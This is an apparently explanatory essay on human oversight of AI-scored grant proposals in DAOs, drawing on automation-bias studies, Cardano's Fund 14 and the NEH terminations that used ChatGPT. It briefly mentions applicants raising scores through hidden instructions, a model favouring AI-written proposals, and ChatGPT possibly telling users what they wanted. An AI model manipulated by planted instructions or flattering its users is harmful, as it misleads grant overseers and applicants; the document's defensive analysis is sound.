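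*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which AI assistance influenced people who screen proposals. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, a programme that supports early-stage social projects. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a health competition. Screeners with AI assistance rejected more entries, especially on subjective criteria. The model's written reasons influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise, so appointing experts would not remove the effect.

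That doesn't prove the screeners made worse decisions, because the model may have been right about the entries they failed. Researchers have to know which of a model's scores are wrong to find out whether people accept its mistakes.

*EduPanel* (2026), which tests a three-agent judge of teaching videos, does this with planted errors. Twelve experts first rated the videos without help, then saw the judge's scores and reasons and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the judge's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the judge could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the changes. They used the experts' unaided ratings as the standard of comparison because the later ones might already have moved towards the judge's.

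A DAO can copy this method if it removes the planted errors before any decision takes effect. It should also plant harder errors than *EduPanel*, which left out cases where experts had no clear consensus or where spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Reviewers would need outside knowledge to spot an invented claim of 40,000 users, for example.

The choice of reviewers also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had added to tables of emissions data. Participants who viewed AI less favourably changed more labels, including some correct ones, but they left fewer errors in place and were more accurate overall. This comparison covers only the minority of participants who answered a survey about their attitudes. Still, a DAO that recruits reviewers from enthusiasts for AI governance may be choosing the people least likely to notice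 mistakes.

The accuracy of the first three screens made no difference to how participants treated the next seven. A reviewer who notices an early mistake by the model may therefore be no more careful afterwards.

People who wrongly change correct results can do more harm than good. Suppose planted errors show that a DAO's reviewers correct 70% of wrong decisions and wrongly reverse 10% of right ones. If the model gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the reviewers fix 35 and spoil 95, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 110. In general, if reviewers correct a share $h$ of wrong decisions and reverse a share $f$ of right ones, review reduces the number of errors only when the model's error rate $q$ satisfies

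$$q > \frac{f}{h+f}$$

With these figures, the model has to be wrong more than 12.5% of the time. This is a good reason to send reviewers the cases the model is most likely to get wrong, and to have them write down their own view before they see its score.

### Separate scores in Cardano's Fund 14

A member of the community around Cardano, a blockchain network with its own grants programme, published a complete example of separate scoring. *Fund 14 Assessments Through a Governance Lens* describes how the member searched 1,161 proposals in two categories and picked out about 40 that concerned Cardano's governance. The assessments were the member's own, and the Cardano Foundation did not endorse them.

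The reviewer read each proposal in full, collected evidence and scored it on six criteria: fit with the funding category, clarity of the plan, effectiveness, sustainability, the team's experience and relevance to adoption. A language model then scored the same proposals on the same criteria without access to the reviewer's scores. Whenever the two scores differed by two points or more on a criterion, the reviewer reread the proposal, looked for missed evidence and recorded why they kept or changed their score. The reviewer also wrote the final reasons and cast the vote.

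Each criterion could receive only 1, 3 or 5, so any disagreement was at least two points, and the rule in practice meant rereading the proposal after every disagreement. A DAO that scores from 0 to 100 would have to choose a gap that noise alone would rarely produce. If the model's scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 and the reviewer's with one of 8, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25+64}$, or about 9.4. Noise would then produce a gap of at least 20 points on about 3% of criteria. With six criteria and independent errors, the DAO would reread nearly one proposal in five because of noise, which is probably tolerable.

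Small disagreements mattered because the reviewer used a set of minimums instead of a weighted sum. A "yes" required a strong fit, high clarity, at least medium effectiveness and sustainability, a team with some relevant experience, and a measurable effect on governance. If a proposal met all the other conditions, lowering its sustainability score from 3 to 1 changed the vote from "yes" to "no". The published tables contain 19 yes votes and 22 no votes.

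The reviewer and the model agreed most on category fit and clarity, which the fund's rules spell out. They differed most on effectiveness and sustainability, which depend more on knowing how Cardano's governance works. The reviewer reports changing ratings only when new evidence appeared, but doesn't report how many ratings differed or changed, so it's hard to judge how much the model contributed.

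One no vote shows the kind of value conflict that a fixed list of criteria can miss. A team wanted to build a private voting app that relied on Midnight, a separate blockchain. The reviewer criticised the proposal's vague targets and lack of a plan for sustaining the app, but also opposed spending any of Cardano's treasury on Midnight projects. None of the six criteria covers that issue, so nothing in them would have prompted an automated judge to raise it. A single reviewer shouldn't settle it either. Members could vote on a general rule, so that applicants know the rule before they apply.

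Comparing two scores for the same proposal also can't show whether the reviewer applies the same standard to different proposals. A risk-management tool without a commercial plan received a medium rating for sustainability because future community funding might support it. A simple voting app failed because it had no credible plan beyond publishing its code. There may be good reasons for the difference, but someone would have to read the two decisions side by side to know to ask for them.

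Separate scoring works best where people and models make different mistakes. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers' scores averaged about 3.5 for both AI-written and human-written research proposals. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written ones an average of 4.47 and the human-written ones 3.59. A person's separate score would expose that bias, whereas a second model might well share it. If an invented fact misleads both the person and the model, their scores agree, so nobody rereads the proposal.

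### Choosing which proposals to review

Separate scoring saves no reading time, so a DAO with 500 proposals may have to be selective. Suppose 15 of the 500 have manipulated their way to a high score, and each proposal has a 10% chance of a human check. The chance that reviewers check at least one manipulated proposal is

$$1 - 0.9^{15} = 0.79$$

On average, reviewers check only 1.5 of the 15 manipulated proposals, and they find all of those only if they recognise every manipulation they read. If they recognise only 60% of the manipulations they read, the chance of finding at least one falls to 60% and the average number found falls to 0.9.

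Many of those checks go to proposals that the model has already rejected. If 100 proposals pass and all 15 manipulated ones are among them, checking 50 of the passing proposals at random would cover an average of 7.5 manipulated ones, compared with 1.5 before.

Checking only scores near the cut-off protects well against noise but poorly against cheating. If the cut-off is 60 and reviewers check only scores from 56 to 64, they won't see a request whose score a hidden instruction has raised from 45 to 85. Checking only the proposals that software flags has a similar weakness, because reviewers don't see the attacks that the software misses.

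A better rule compares what a review saves with what it costs. Let $L$ be the loss from leaving a wrong decision in place, $M$ the loss from reversing a right one, and $c$ the cost of the review. Review is worthwhile when

$$q\,h\,L - (1-q)\,f\,M > c$$

The cases to review are borderline, disputed and high-value proposals, plus a random sample of the rest. $q$ is high near the cut-off, where noise could easily have changed the result, and when the agents disagree. $L$ is high for large requests. The DAO doesn't really know $q$ for the remaining proposals, so it needs random checks to estimate it.

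Human review may be worth its cost on more requests than a DAO expects. Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of the requests it approves, and the reviewers have the same error rates as before. A wrong approval loses the whole grant, while wrongly reversing a correct approval costs a tenth of it, because the applicant can usually win on appeal. If a review costs $100, the expected saving exceeds that cost for any approved request above about $3,900. For the developers' $50,000 request, the expected saving after paying for the review is $1,175. A DAO that makes grants of this size should probably have someone read every request before paying it, and select which ones to review only when there are more than people are willing to read.

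The table shows one way to allocate human reviews when there is capacity for only 100. The numbers are invented, and each proposal belongs in the first row that fits it.

| Reason for review | Proposals | Reviewed | Manipulated | Manipulated and reviewed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 points of the cut-off | 60 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Clear pass, large request | 15 | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Clear pass, disputed | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
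| Any other clear pass | 45 | 9 at random | 6 | 1.2 |
| Any other rejection | 370 | 6 at random | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 100 | 15 | 10.2 |

A proposal is "disputed" here if the agents' scores were far apart, the stored text didn't match the visible page, or a member objected. Checking 100 of the 500 proposals at random would cover only three manipulated ones. The advantage over random checking depends on which rows the manipulated proposals fall in, and applicants who know the rules will try to get theirs into the fourth row.

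The DAO can improve the result by reviewing the other 36 proposals if any of the nine random checks in the fourth row finds manipulation. Those checks have a 76% chance of including at least one of the six manipulated proposals. The follow-up review raises the average number covered from 10.2 to 13.6 of 15 and adds about 27 reviews on average.

Applicants can also adapt to a limit on amounts. If large requests start at $100,000, some teams will ask for $99,000 or split one project into three. The DAO should add up related requests before applying the limit. It should also draw the random cases only after the deadline.

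### Appeals

An appeal brings in information that the model and the first reviewer lacked, because applicants know their own proposals best. But appeals mostly correct wrong rejections, since a team that won a grant by cheating won't appeal. Members therefore need a right to challenge approvals too.

Both kinds of appeal have to finish before the money is paid out. The usual delay of one to three days after a blockchain vote is probably too short. A week would give members a realistic chance to read a decision and object.

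An appeal should have to identify a mistake, such as a misread budget, an overlooked passage or a criterion that the model applied wrongly. It shouldn't simply lead to another run. A person who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal and read the proposal before seeing any score. A randomly drawn panel of members, like Buterin's jury, could do this.

Deposits would discourage frivolous appeals, but they would also exclude people without money. Cardano requires a refundable deposit of 100,000 ada, its currency, to put a formal governance action to a vote. Three proposals in the Fund 14 review asked for money to build services that would help people pool or borrow that deposit. One free appeal per applicant, with a strict word limit, would be fairer.

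The number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. Confident, fluent applicants are more likely to appeal, and others may assume the computer was right. Random checks of rejected proposals give a less biased estimate. Six checks per round are too few, so the DAO would have to combine several rounds. If 50 checks found no wrong rejections, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be about 6%.

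When an appeal reveals a fault in the prompt or the software, the DAO should rescore every proposal that the fault affected. Otherwise the correction helps only the team that appealed.

### A chatbot's verdicts on US humanities grants

A court case in the United States shows what can happen when officials use a chatbot's brief answers without checking them properly. In April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and culture. The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes how officials chose which grants to terminate.

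Under the agency's ordinary procedure, experts and staff assess each application, a council makes a recommendation, and the chair decides. The council may let the chair decide alone on applications for up to $30,000, but it must review those decisions afterwards, and their total can't exceed 10% of the relevant annual funding. A DAO could similarly let a model decide small requests alone, with a cap on their total and a later review by people.

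The 2025 terminations followed a different process. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and some other subjects. NEH staff rated existing grants by how closely they related to these subjects. Justin Fox, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then gave ChatGPT the short spreadsheet description of each grant rated "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

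ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the applications.

Several faults from earlier sections appear here, including an undefined criterion and a verdict written before its reason. The wording "relate at all" was also very easy to satisfy. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city governments, but its explanation only summarised the project.

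The model also answered yes for a plan to digitise African American newspapers. Under the law that created the NEH, the agency must support work on minority cultures, so this grant fitted its purpose. A better model or a clearer prompt wouldn't have solved this, because the criterion conflicted with the law.

The wording of the question could by itself explain many of the yes answers, although ChatGPT may have inferred which answer its users wanted, as McMahon suggests. It's also unclear how much the answers changed the outcome. DOGE used keyword searches too, and it spared only about 40 grants from the previous administration while listing about 1,477 for cancellation. In many cases, ChatGPT may have supplied a reason for a decision that officials would have made anyway.

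Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, could have been the human check. Nobody told him that Fox had used ChatGPT, but he noticed that some of the reasons showed no connection to DEI and asked DOGE to spare those grants. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then sent the termination letters under McDonald's name.

McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had blamed ChatGPT for any viewpoint discrimination. She answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

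The legal fault lay in who decided and on what grounds, so a different tool would not have fixed it. In a separate case, University of California researchers objected that officials had selected grants by keywords such as "diversity". The Supreme Court left in place a ruling that keeps $59 million of those grants funded for now, Mint reported in *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End 'DEI' Grants*.

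Grant recipients had little to appeal against. One version of the letter cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, but gave no reason specific to the project. When they sued, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed that AI had been used. It produced about 3,700 more after the court ordered a fuller record. Cybergov, by contrast, publishes its models' inputs and outputs, so an applicant can look for a mistake without suing.

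### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the evidence, enough time to read it and the power to act on it. McDonald recognised some of the errors but couldn't correct them. Fox and Cavanaugh, who could overrule him, hadn't read the applications and had no experience with grants or the humanities.

The reviewer should read and score the proposal before seeing the model's result. Each of the model's scores should then come with the passages that support it, and software should confirm that those passages appear in the proposal. The reviewer also needs to see how much the scores varied between runs, and the score and explanation from any agent that disagreed with the rest. The reviewer's file should separate verified facts from claims that only the applicants have made.

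A model can help more directly by looking for errors, as Teo and colleagues propose for scientific papers. They used models to insert 1,164 contradictions into 257 papers, then tested whether AI review systems could find them. The systems found contradictions more often when they were close to a paper's main claims. Human raters thought that about a third of a small sample of the inserted contradictions didn't flow naturally from the surrounding text, so real errors may be harder to find.

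This kind of help suits a reviewer because it is easy to check. If a model flags that the developers' milestones add up to $62,000 when they requested only $50,000, the reviewer can confirm it in a minute. A score of 40 for "quality of the budget" takes much longer to check and is more likely to sway the reviewer's own opinion.

One person spending an hour on each of the 1,477 NEH grants would have needed about 37 working weeks to review them. DOGE's staff sent the termination letters about three weeks after first meeting the agency's leaders, and Cavanaugh testified that they had pressed McDonald to move faster. At 45 minutes each, the DAO's 100 reviews would take 75 hours, or seven and a half hours for each of ten reviewers. The DAO should pay reviewers the same whether or not they agree with the model, and postpone payments if the reviews aren't finished.

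Reviewers have to be able to overrule both approvals and rejections. Under the plan to let Polkadot members change a model's vote only to an abstention, members could block a bad approval but could not approve a good proposal that the model had rejected. The DAO should also require a written reason whether reviewers agree with the model or overrule it, because tired reviewers will agree if only overruling takes extra work.

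Reviewers can agree with most recommendations and still be exercising judgment. NEH chairs accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because experts and staff had already examined the applications. A DAO can test whether its reviewers are still exercising judgment by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Reviewers who approve 95% of a model's recommendations but catch nine of ten planted errors are evidently reading the proposals. If they catch only two, the model's recommendations are in effect the DAO's decisions, although members never voted for that arrangement.
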